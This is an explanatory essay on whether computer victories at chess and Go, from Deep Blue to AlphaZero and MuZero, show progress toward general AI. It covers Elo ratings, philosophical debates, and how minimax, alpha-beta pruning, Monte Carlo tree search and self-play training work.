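# Do victories at chess and other games show progress toward general AI?

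## What are game milestones, and what is in dispute?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a game milestone is the first time a program beats the best human players, or the best earlier programs, at a game that people find hard. Computer scientists have used chess to test their ideas since about 1950, when Claude Shannon and Alan Turing each designed a chess program on paper. Almost everyone now accepts that machines play chess and Go better than people do, but they disagree about what this means for general AI, a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can.

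Most of the argument concerns a few results. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York. According to IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament speed. An earlier version had won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match 4–2. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee was among the strongest players of Go, an East Asian game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Experts had thought that even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat 2020).

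AlphaZero followed in December 2017. By then chess programs had been stronger than people for years, so DeepMind tested it against other programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report three 100-game matches. Against Stockfish, a leading program built only for chess, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 and lost 8 at shogi, or Japanese chess, and beat a version of AlphaGo 60–40 at Go. DeepMind's list of milestones, in Moufarek and Bolton (2026), *From Atari to EVE Online*, also includes 49 Atari video games and the strategy game StarCraft II.

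### What a board game fixes in advance

A common objection to reading much into these results appears in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026): "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not." Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, so sceptics are not the only people who raise this point.

A game has perfect information when every player can see everything that has happened so far. This includes the game's history as well as the current position. In chess, the board alone does not show whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle, but both players saw the move. A chess player's intentions are private, but the definition covers only moves already made. If two players must move at the same moment, Plaat classes the game as having imperfect information, because each player holds a relevant secret when choosing.

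A game can be hard even when players see the whole board, and a player may still have no idea what move to make. Checkers has about 10^18 possible positions, and researchers have proved by computer that perfect play from both sides ends in a draw. Chess has about 10^47 positions, and Go has about 10^170.

Chess has several other convenient properties, and people who say "perfect information" often mean these as well. The rules are known, there are no dice, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The number of legal moves is finite, around 35 in a typical position, and the game ends in a clear win, loss or draw. A game can have any of these properties without the others. Alex's Notes, an online reader's summary of a standard AI textbook, gives two examples. A solitaire player knows all the rules but cannot see all the cards, while someone who opens a new computer game may see the whole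 map but not know what the buttons do.

| Activity | Everything visible? | Rules known? | Free of chance? | Two opposed players? | Finite list of moves? | Clear result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 250 at a time | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | Yes | No, dice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | No, hidden cards | Yes | No, the deal | Often more than two | Yes, but with a huge range of bets | Yes, in money |
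| Running a shop | No | In part | No | No, many people with partly shared interests | No | In part |

Backgammon differs from chess in only one column. Poker differs in more, but it still has fixed rules and a way to count winnings. A shop can measure its profit, but somebody has to decide whether this month's profit counts for more than next year's customers, and there is no list of everything a shopkeeper might try. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses the economist Herbert Simon's term "well-structured" for problems that, like the games and unlike the shop, have a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves between them.

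The objection has more than one version. Kelly's is about hidden facts. Moufarek and Bolton, at the same company, object instead that the real world lacks "scores and rule books". A program that wins at poker has dealt with hidden cards, but its success doesn't answer the objection about scores and rules.

### The Elo rating

Playing strength at chess comes as a number. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system, FIDE (the international chess federation) adopted it in 1970, and AI researchers use it for programs too. A player's Elo rating goes up and down with results, and the difference between two ratings gives the score to expect when the players meet. In the form that Plus, a mathematics magazine, prints, the expected score of player A against player B is

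E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where Ra and Rb are the two ratings. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose A has 2400 points and B has 2000. The exponent is then (2000 − 2400)/400, which is −1; ten to the power −1 is 0.1; and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games A should collect some 91 points. That need not mean 91 wins, since 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses come to the same total.

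The divisor of 400 is a convention. American chess officials had already defined a "class" of players as 200 points wide. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (University at Buffalo, 2024) explains that dividing by 400 gives a player with a one-class lead an expected score of about 76%, close to three quarters. FIDE uses a printed table based on a slightly different curve, and gives a 400-point lead an expected score of 92% (FIDE, 2023).

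After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. Such a player who is rated 400 points above an opponent gains less than one point for a win and loses about nine for a defeat, so players can't raise their ratings far by beating weak opponents.

Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared Elo predictions with about 2.1 million games between strong human players and found them largely accurate. The main error arose because the formula ignores who moves first. White scored about 0.04 points a game more than predicted, an advantage worth about 35 rating points. The predictions are less accurate when the rating gap is very large. The statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted in Friedel's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (2025), looked at 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799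 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%, while FIDE's table implies 98% or more.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. If every player gained 500 points, no prediction would change. The engines in Berg's second data set, rated as high as 3,496, had played one another, so comparing that figure with Magnus Carlsen's rating of 2,872 when Berg wrote requires games that link engines and human players.

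Researchers still have good reasons to like such a measure. Plaat points out that a game's rules limit what a program has to handle, and that the result shows indisputably who did better. In August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* added reasons that apply to newer systems. A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful as scores approach 100%, and the answers may have been in a model's training data. Human judges' ratings depend partly on their tastes. Games have these problems to a lesser degree, since a game gets harder whenever the opponent improves.

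### From a score to an ability

A high Elo rating measures skill at one game. Whether it is evidence of progress toward general AI depends on what kind of system earned it. A narrow system, such as Deep Blue or Stockfish, can do only one kind of task. A general-purpose model can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which can draft a contract, write code and play chess.

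An AI system's skill can be rated separately from the breadth of its abilities. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, another name for general AI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) restates the idea behind the levels, that a system should be both highly capable and highly general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes an adapted copy of the levels, which lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow AI on a par with the top 1% of skilled adults. It lists AlphaZero and Stockfish one level higher, as narrow AI that outperforms every human.

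AlphaZero is hard to classify as "general" or "narrow". Silver and colleagues used one learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings, but they trained a separate copy for each game, so each trained program could play only one. People who call AlphaZero "general" are usually referring to the procedure, while those who call it "narrow" are usually referring to the trained programs.

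General AI would have to do many open-ended tasks, where nobody has fully fixed the goal, the permitted actions or the standard of success in advance. Running the shop is one, and Roitblat gives a larger example, climate change. The problem could be defined as taking carbon out of the air, emitting less, or building barriers like the one that protects Venice. Someone has to choose a definition before the search for solutions can start, and afterwards there may be no agreed way to tell whether the choice was right.

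Nobody can measure general ability directly, so testers measure a proxy instead. Intelligence tests for children have always worked this way. Vocabulary, for example, is easy to count and roughly tracks other signs of intelligence. But a proxy that works for one group can fail for another. Roitblat notes that it would be absurd to give an English vocabulary test to a child who grew up speaking Spanish.

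Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several ways to check it. One is to ask whether the test's tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. Another is to see whether scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and not with scores on tests of something else. Applying this second check to chess as a test of general ability would mean seeing whether the systems with the best chess ratings also do best at planning a budget or learning an unfamiliar job.

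Testers rarely carry out such checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 56 AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), holds that few if any benchmarks have had their construct validity established. It found that one benchmark score meant to measure social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did, so the score may have been measuring reasoning instead.

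### Three claims

People who disagree about whether chess shows progress toward general AI are often defending and attacking different claims.

The boldest claim is that a program shows general ability by winning at chess or Go. Kasparov came close to saying this after playing Deep Blue, when he spoke of having seen "something similar to an artificial intellect". Google makes a more cautious version of the claim for general-purpose models, arguing that games require strategic reasoning, long-term planning and adaptation to an opponent all at once. Roitblat rejects the inference altogether. A program could get the same score on a test whether its method works widely or only on that test. The inference therefore commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent: a general intelligence would win, this program won, so this program is a general intelligence. Judging the claim requires evidence of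 what else the same program can do.

A second claim is that the techniques behind a victory go on to work elsewhere, whatever the winning program itself can do. IBM says Deep Blue's design was later used in financial modelling and drug research. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) presents AlphaGo as the forerunner of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements. One can accept this and still think that AlphaGo had no ability outside Go. The claim may also hold for some milestones and not others. Silver and colleagues said that adapting the older chess programs to other problems took significant human effort. The evidence for or against the claim is what happened to a technique after the match.

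The remaining claim is that a game victory helps to predict when general AI will come. Lee Sedol, looking back after ten years, called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". Hassabis stresses that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible, and a forecaster might take that as a sign that experts underestimate the pace of AI in general. This claim is independent of the other two. A victory due entirely to faster hardware would bring no new method, but it could still be evidence about the speed of hardware. A new method might spread to a dozen fields without anyone knowing how many more such methods general AI needs. People were also making forecasts before these victories. Plaat recalls that around the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that founded the field, many predicted human-level machine intelligence within 20 years. Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov 41 years after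 the workshop.

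## Why was chess expected to require general intelligence?

When computers were new, only people could play chess well, and the best players had a reputation for brilliance. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, an interview for Conversations with Tyler, Kasparov said it was natural for the founders of computer science to pick chess, because people had treated it for centuries as a mark of unique intelligence and the founders knew little about Go or shogi.

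Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave four reasons for starting with chess: its moves and goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, people generally believe that skilful play takes "thinking", and the game's separate steps suit a digital computer. He wrote that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

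These reasons conflict, because the exact rules and separate steps that make chess easy to hand over to a computer may also let a computer play well without the thinking that people do.

Shannon mainly hoped that the methods developed for chess would act as a "wedge" into other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody. These problems all involve symbols more than numbers, require trial and error guided by something like judgement, and have answers that are better or worse instead of simply right or wrong.

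In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that if someone could devise a successful chess machine, they would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The claim makes most sense for the kind of machine they were building. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, their program was the first meant to imitate the way human grandmasters play.

In the 1950s there was a good argument that a strong chess program would need something like intelligence, because it would have to know which moves to ignore. Shannon calculated that a machine examining every possible continuation to the end of the game would face about 10^120 of them and need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Even looking three moves ahead for each side meant examining about a billion positions. At a millionth of a second per position, a speed Shannon called very optimistic,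 that would take over 16 minutes a move and still produce weak chess. Human masters examined far fewer positions. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud, one of them considered just 44 positions before choosing a move.

The argument depended on computers staying slow. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a history of the Deep Blue match and its aftermath, reports that Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million possibilities a second. That is 200 times Shannon's optimistic rate, and enough to examine a billion in five seconds.

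The best-known statement of this expectation is in the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter guessed that no mere chess program would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In a 2019 book, quoted by a commenter in the online discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the guess to Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Hearst knew from experiments that experts recognise a position as a certain type that calls for a certain kind of strategy. He argued that programs without this general ability to recognise patterns and concepts would never match the best humans.

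### From strong play to general intelligence

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People who play chess very well use their general intelligence to do it.
2. So playing chess very well requires general intelligence.
3. This machine plays chess very well.
4. So this machine has general intelligence.

This argument is better than the fallacy Roitblat objects to, because if strong play required general intelligence, a strong machine would have to possess it. The mistake is the earlier inference from how people play to how anything must play. As long as every strong player was a person, nobody had seen skill at chess without all the other human abilities, so nobody could tell which of those abilities the game needed.

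After beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors in 1989, Kasparov said that no computer could beat the world champion, because one that did would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about people, which he thought was impossible. Deep Blue beat him in 1997, although it could do none of those things.

People come to chess with a general ability to learn. Hoekenga describes a study by the psychologist Neil Charness, who followed one player for nine years as herose from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. At the end the player analysed positions no more extensively than at the start, but knew many more positions and strategies. A person who can learn chess this way can also learn bookkeeping or Portuguese. Deep Blue evaluated positions using up to 8,000 features, most of which IBM's engineers programmed by hand with advice from grandmasters,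 so the people who built it had done most of the learning. AlphaZero learned chess by itself, but each trained copy could play only one game, so a machine can learn chess without being able to learn much else.

After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis described how narrow the machine's skill was. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that Deep Blue could produce a move of extraordinary quality but could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved but still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering play there. Kasparov tried this again in the second game of their 1997 match, offering a pawn that he expected Deep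 Blue to take, but it left the pawn and continued its own attack. Davis had allowed for such an outcome, saying that the power to abstract would still matter even if a later program overcame it at chess. That may well be true, but accepting it means giving up chess as a test of that power.

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. Computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving things and moving about. This is called Moravec's paradox. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* illustrates it with arithmetic. The processor in a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, because multiplication is simple and the human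 brain didn't evolve to do it. Machines beat people at chess by a much smaller margin, because chess rewards a sense of pattern, which people have, as well as checking thousands of lines of play, which people do badly.

Moravec's paradox undermines the belief that chess must draw on the highest mental powers because people find it so hard. The paradox describes the order in which machines acquired skills and doesn't limit which skills they can acquire. The same essay lists recognising objects in photographs among the tasks at which people beat machines until recently.

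### Climbing trees and reaching the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the view that a chess program is a step toward human intelligence. This view assumes that narrow programs and human intelligence lie on one continuous path, so that any improvement in the programs is progress toward human intelligence. Dreyfus told Hoekenga that this was like saying an ape that climbed a tree was making progress toward flying to the moon. Mitchell's 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, lists the same assumption first among four fallacies. She argues that common sense is the recurring obstacle for forecasts based on it.

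Dreyfus's comparison shows that one kind of progress need not lead to another, but it cannot show that chess programs are an example. People know that climbing trees does not lead to the moon because they know how astronauts got there, but in 1997 there was no general AI whose history they could check. Dreyfus therefore needed a separate reason to think that chess was not on the path to general AI. He argued that human intelligence comes from having a body and dealing with the world, and that fast calculation in a game with formal rules reveals nothing about it.

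Dreyfus was right about the limits of Deep Blue's technique. David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, told Hoekenga in 2007 that Deep Blue's brute force would not help much with problems such as vision, and the systems that eventually learned to recognise images and translate languages were neural networks trained on large amounts of data. But Dreyfus seems to have asked too much in requiring a body, since language models have none and can translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry.

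John Searle, another philosopher whom Hoekenga interviewed, denied that Deep Blue played chess. It did not know that one piece was a knight and another a rook, so in his view it was a tool people used to play chess, much as they use an abacus to add. Searle's objection concerns consciousness and understanding, and it would apply equally to a program that ran a shop at a profit. Even if correct, it does not settle whether chess programs brought machines any closer to doing what people do.

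### The fruit fly

Chess could also have been useful to study even if the programs themselves were not intelligent. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and multiplies quickly. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", adopted the comparison, and by 1997 he was using it to criticize computer chess. He wrote that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

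Early programmers mostly followed Shannon's advice and had their programs pick out a few promising moves to examine, as a person would. In the 1960s, a program from Moscow that examined every move to a fixed depth beat a selective one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Annual computer tournaments began in the 1970s, hardware got faster, and programmers turned increasingly to brute force. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes how a subject that began as a way to gain insight into the human mind became a quest to get the most out of hardware and software, with victory over the best humans as the measure of success. The historian Nathan Ensmenger similarly argued in 2012 that the choice of chess had unintentionally steered AI research toward deep search and away from questions about how people think.

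In a remark quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, McCarthy gave a reason why the methods used in chess programs might not work on other problems. He said that the programs capture some human abilities but rely on the limited branching of the game's tree of moves.

Research on computer chess did produce some science. Regan credits it with advances in search methods and in making many processors work together. Psychologists got even more from the game, because players have accurate ratings and will describe their thoughts aloud. Much of what de Groot and Charness learned about expertise came from chess. Hearst mistakenly treated a sound finding about human experts as a requirement for machines.

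### What Hofstadter and Kasparov made of it

When Deep Blue won its opening game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter at first changed his opinion of chess rather than of computers. He said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. A player could bypass deep thinking, he said, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. In *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, a 2013 profile that Longreads excerpted, he still said that Deep Blue's good play revealed nothing about how people play.

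Speaking to engineers at Google in May 2014, Hofstadter called his old guess "dead wrong". According to Mitchell, the rapid improvement of chess programs in the 1980s and 1990s had first made him doubt that human-level AI was far off. In Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he listed Kasparov's defeat, then the victories at Go, then machine translation and poetry, as events that had brought down his core beliefs. He now feared that computers would soon overtake people altogether. Kasparov's defeat had not persuaded him of this at the time. He came to see it as an early event in a series once machines had begun to handle language, using methods quite unlike Deep Blue's.

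Some twenty years after his match against Deep Blue, Kasparov (2017) wrote that the machine did not understand chess, or even know that it was playing, but played very well. A year later he told a conference that it had been "as intelligent as your alarm clock", as Vanian (2018) reported in *Garry Kasparov Talks Artificial Intelligence, Deep Blue, and AlphaGo Zero*. He said it did not have to be perfect, only to make fewer mistakes than its opponent. So Kasparov no longer believes, as he did in 1989, that a machine would need every other human talent to beat the champion.

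On The James Altucher Show, in *Garry Kasparov on Deep Blue, Fear, and the Future of AI*, Kasparov also said that Turing and Shannon were wrong to regard a win over the world champion as proof of artificial intelligence. This is unfair to Shannon, whose 1950 article aimed only at a "tolerably good" game and left open the possibility that chess does not require thinking. Shannon also advised against designing the machine's strategy "in our own image", because computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition.

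### Moving the goalposts

Many AI researchers complain that people stop calling a feat intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. Henry Lieberman, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Hoekenga the example of software that turns scanned pages into editable text. This was once a hard problem in AI, but people stopped thinking of it as AI after the software started coming free with every scanner. Just before the 1997 match, Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to IBM's claim that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, since it did not imitate human thought. Korf worried that AI would be left with only its failures. Ten years later he minded less, and compared the field to the "natural philosophy" of Newton's day, which lost physics and biology as they became separate sciences.

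Some of the reasons people gave for discounting Deep Blue were poor. One was that it could not move its own pieces, which has no bearing on how well it chose its moves. But learning how a feat was done can be a good reason to reconsider what it shows. If a teacher sets long multiplication to see whether pupils have learned the method, a page of right answers is no longer evidence of that once the teacher discovers that the pupil used a calculator. Chess had served as a proxy for general intelligence because nobody knew how to play it well without general intelligence, and Deep Blue provided a way.

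A sceptic who revises in this way should say what would count next and accept the result. Hofstadter more or less did. After giving up on chess, he still held that music and literature were different. In a lecture at the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play two pieces, a little-known Chopin mazurka and an imitation by a computer program called EMI, and asked the audience to guess which was which. Many of the music faculty took the program's piece for the real Chopin. Hofstadter did not explain this away, and told the Google engineers that it had terrified him.

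Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, defended Deep Blue in the *New York Times* days after the 1997 match. He wrote that saying it doesn't really think about chess is like saying an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to argue that the machine did not think. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* varies the comparison in a way that helps explain how both could use it. An airplane is faster than the sprinter Usain Bolt, but nobody would say that it is "really running". People disagree about whether "thinking" names a result, as "flying" does, or a particular way of achieving one, as "running" does.

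Whether we call Deep Blue intelligent does not settle what else it can do. McDermott called it "a little bit intelligent" and accepted that it lacked breadth and flexibility, but he regarded it as a small step toward a machine that would have both. Dreyfus denied that it was such a step.

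## How do programs win at chess and Go?

Deep Blue and AlphaZero appeared twenty years apart, but they choose moves in broadly the same way. Both explore positions that could follow from the current one, a process called tree search, and estimate how good those positions are. Plaat traces this combination to the earliest days of computer chess, and remembers asking whether intelligence could be so simple. The two programs differ in where their estimates come from and how they select which lines of play to follow.

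### Minimax and Deep Blue

Suppose the computer can choose between three moves, A, B and C, and its opponent has three replies to each. The program scores each of the nine resulting positions in pawns, and a positive score means the computer is ahead.

| Computer's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +8 | 0 | −2 |
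| C | 0 | +5 | +4 | 0 |

Move B could lead to the best position in the table, but only if the opponent blundered. The minimax rule assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the computer, so each move is worth the lowest score in its row. The computer then plays A, the move worth most. In a deeper tree, the computer works backward from the last positions in the same way, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

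The program can find this answer without examining all nine positions. By choosing A, the computer can secure +1. The first reply to B scores −2, and the opponent is free to choose it, so B is worth at most −2. That is below +1, so the program skips the other two replies to B. The first reply to C scores 0, which is also below +1, so the program skips the other two replies to C as well. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same result as full minimax, and here it examines only five positions.

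The saving grows quickly with depth. If a half-move is one player's turn and every position offers b moves, a search d half-moves deep ends in b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this to about b^(d/2) at best. One good reply is enough to reject a move, so at every other level of the tree the program can often look at one move instead of all b. (For even d, the exact minimum is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which gives five in the example.) A program gets the full saving only if it tries the best moves first. Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues described it in 2017, uses a quick shallow search to order the moves before each deeper search.

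Programmers in the 1970s found that each extra half-move a chess program searched ahead added about 200 points to its rating. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, estimated in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that each extra half-move multiplied the number of positions by about 38, or by about six with pruning. At Deep Blue's later speed of 200 million positions a second, a program can cover 36 billion positions in three minutes. That is enough to search between six and seven half-moves ahead without pruning, or between 13 and 14 with it.

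Even a search that looks 14 half-moves ahead rarely reaches the end of a game, so the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores unfinished positions. The formula counts the pieces and adds or subtracts for features such as a sheltered king or a well-supported pawn. Deep Thought's formula had about 120 adjustable weights. Its builders set them partly by computer, looking for the values that best matched the moves masters played in 900 games.

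The evaluation can be badly wrong if the search stops at the wrong moment. If it stops after the computer captures a knight but before the opponent captures something back, the program will play for a gain that doesn't exist. Hsu and colleagues call this the horizon effect and report that it can make a computer throw away pieces in a way that even the weakest human players do not. Programs reduce the problem by continuing the search until the exchange of captures ends. Hsu also had the machine look further ahead wherever one side had only one good reply, which in one game let it announce mate within 19 moves.

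Deep Blue did all this on a much larger scale. It ran on a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each holding 16 chips made only for chess, according to slides presented at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The designers aimed to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip, along with terms to correct the known weaknesses of computers. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory over Kasparov to the chips, the parallel hardware, the search extensions, the complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

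Hsu and colleagues wrote that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing", and the same was true of its successor.

### AlphaZero's network and search

This design did not work well for Go, where a player has about 250 moves to choose from each turn. Plaat's generation of programmers had learned minimax and believed that a program must try every move, since one that looks harmless may begin a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples some lines of play and skips others by design. It did much better than minimax at Go, but programs using it remained at the level of strong amateurs until DeepMind combined it with neural networks.

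AlphaZero's neural network is a very large formula containing numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The network takes a position as input and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, indicating how promising the move looks before any search. The other is the expected result, given as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

The search uses both outputs. It consists of hundreds or thousands of simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At every position along the way, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

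Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

The terms are:

- Q(a) is the average result that earlier simulations found after move a. It favours moves that have turned out well.
- P(a) is the network's probability for the move, so moves that look promising get attention first.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through this position, and N(a) is the number that then took move a. The fraction shrinks as a move gets more visits, which leads the search to try neglected moves.
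- c sets how much weight exploration has compared with the results so far.

Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A received 80 of them and has an average result of 0.20 and a network probability of 0.5. Move B received four and has an average of 0.10 and a probability of 0.3. A scores 0.20 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.26, and B scores 0.10 + 0.3 × 10/5, or 0.70. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though its average is lower. If 15 more visits leave B's average unchanged, its score falls to 0.26 while A's rises to 0.27, and the search returns to A.

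A simulation ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position, gets the network's estimate for it, and uses the estimate to update the average for every move on the path. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

Averaging has an advantage over minimax when the estimates come from a neural network. Such estimates contain occasional large errors, and with minimax, the largest error can determine the choice of move. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel errors in opposite directions, as Silver and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

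### Learning from self-play

The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are random too. AlphaZero plays both sides, running a search for each move. When the game ends, the rules give a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this quantity for positions from the games:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result and the network's forecast v. The sum in the middle compares the network's move probabilities p(a) with π(a), the probabilities derived from the search's visit counts, and is smallest when the two agree. The last term discourages very large parameters, which would make the network fit the training games too closely.

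This works because a search of 800 simulations usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the program can train the network on the search's choices. The next search then starts from a better network and produces better moves to train on. Training also uses the final results of the games, since without them the network and the search could both favor moves that lose.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, according to Silver and colleagues' 2017 preprint. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The training took only nine hours because 5,000 specialised processors generated games at the same time. Google DeepMind (2018) says that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but that speed was due more to the number of processors than to any ability to learn from few games.

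In AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish, each program had one minute a move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer test, with three hours a game and 15 extra seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6. This score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points. The lead is modest because the best programs draw most of their games. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves.

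The comparison is not perfectly even, because Stockfish had 44 ordinary processor cores, while AlphaZero had the same number plus four of Google's chips for neural networks. But AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. It was therefore much better at choosing which positions to examine. In 1950, Shannon had hoped for a selective program of this kind.

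### MuZero and the rules

Whenever AlphaZero's search tried a move, a simulator applied the exact rules and returned the next position, so the program did not have to work out the result itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods that rely on a perfect simulator can't be used directly in robotics or industrial control, where nobody has one. The paper's program, MuZero, learns a model to use in place of the simulator.

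MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers. The second takes this list and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and a new list. The third turns any list into move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does with a board position. The search can then run entirely on the lists. Training requires only that the lists lead to accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves, not that they describe the board.

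MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 2,000% on a scale where human testers score 100%, and it beat the previous best program at 42 of them. A version designed to learn from less experience had a median score of 731% after 200 million frames of each game, or more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

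At Go, the learned model remained useful in searches of up to ten seconds, although training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate for the Atari games than for Go.

MuZero's search doesn't need the rules of the game, so it does without one of the advantages that chess gives a program. But it still learned by playing the real game millions of times, and during that practice the game enforced the rules and supplied the result. MuZero also assumes that the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events for later work.

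### What the designers supplied

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of moves during search | Exact rules | Exact rules | Learned model |
| Knowledge of good play | Thousands of hand-made features, grandmaster games | None | None |
| Practice | Little, mostly tuning by its designers | 44 million games of chess against itself | Self-play, or billions of frames of a video game |
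| Measure of success | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss, or points in the video game |
| Form of the problem | Chessboard, fixed list of moves | Board of fixed size, fixed list of moves | Board or screen of fixed size, fixed list of moves |

Across the table, the programs stop using human knowledge of good play, and then stop using the rules in their search. They all still have a clear measure of success and a problem with a fixed form, and the ones that learn for themselves also need fast, plentiful practice. A shopkeeper has none of these. Practising a decision millions of times would require millions of shops, and the results of a single decision might take a year to appear.

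AlphaZero's designers also adapted the program to each game in smaller ways, which Silver and colleagues listed in 2017. They arranged the input as a grid to match the board, included information about castling and repeated positions, scaled the random exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and ended very long games. Somebody who understood the game had therefore set up the problem before learning began, although none of this was advice on how to play well.

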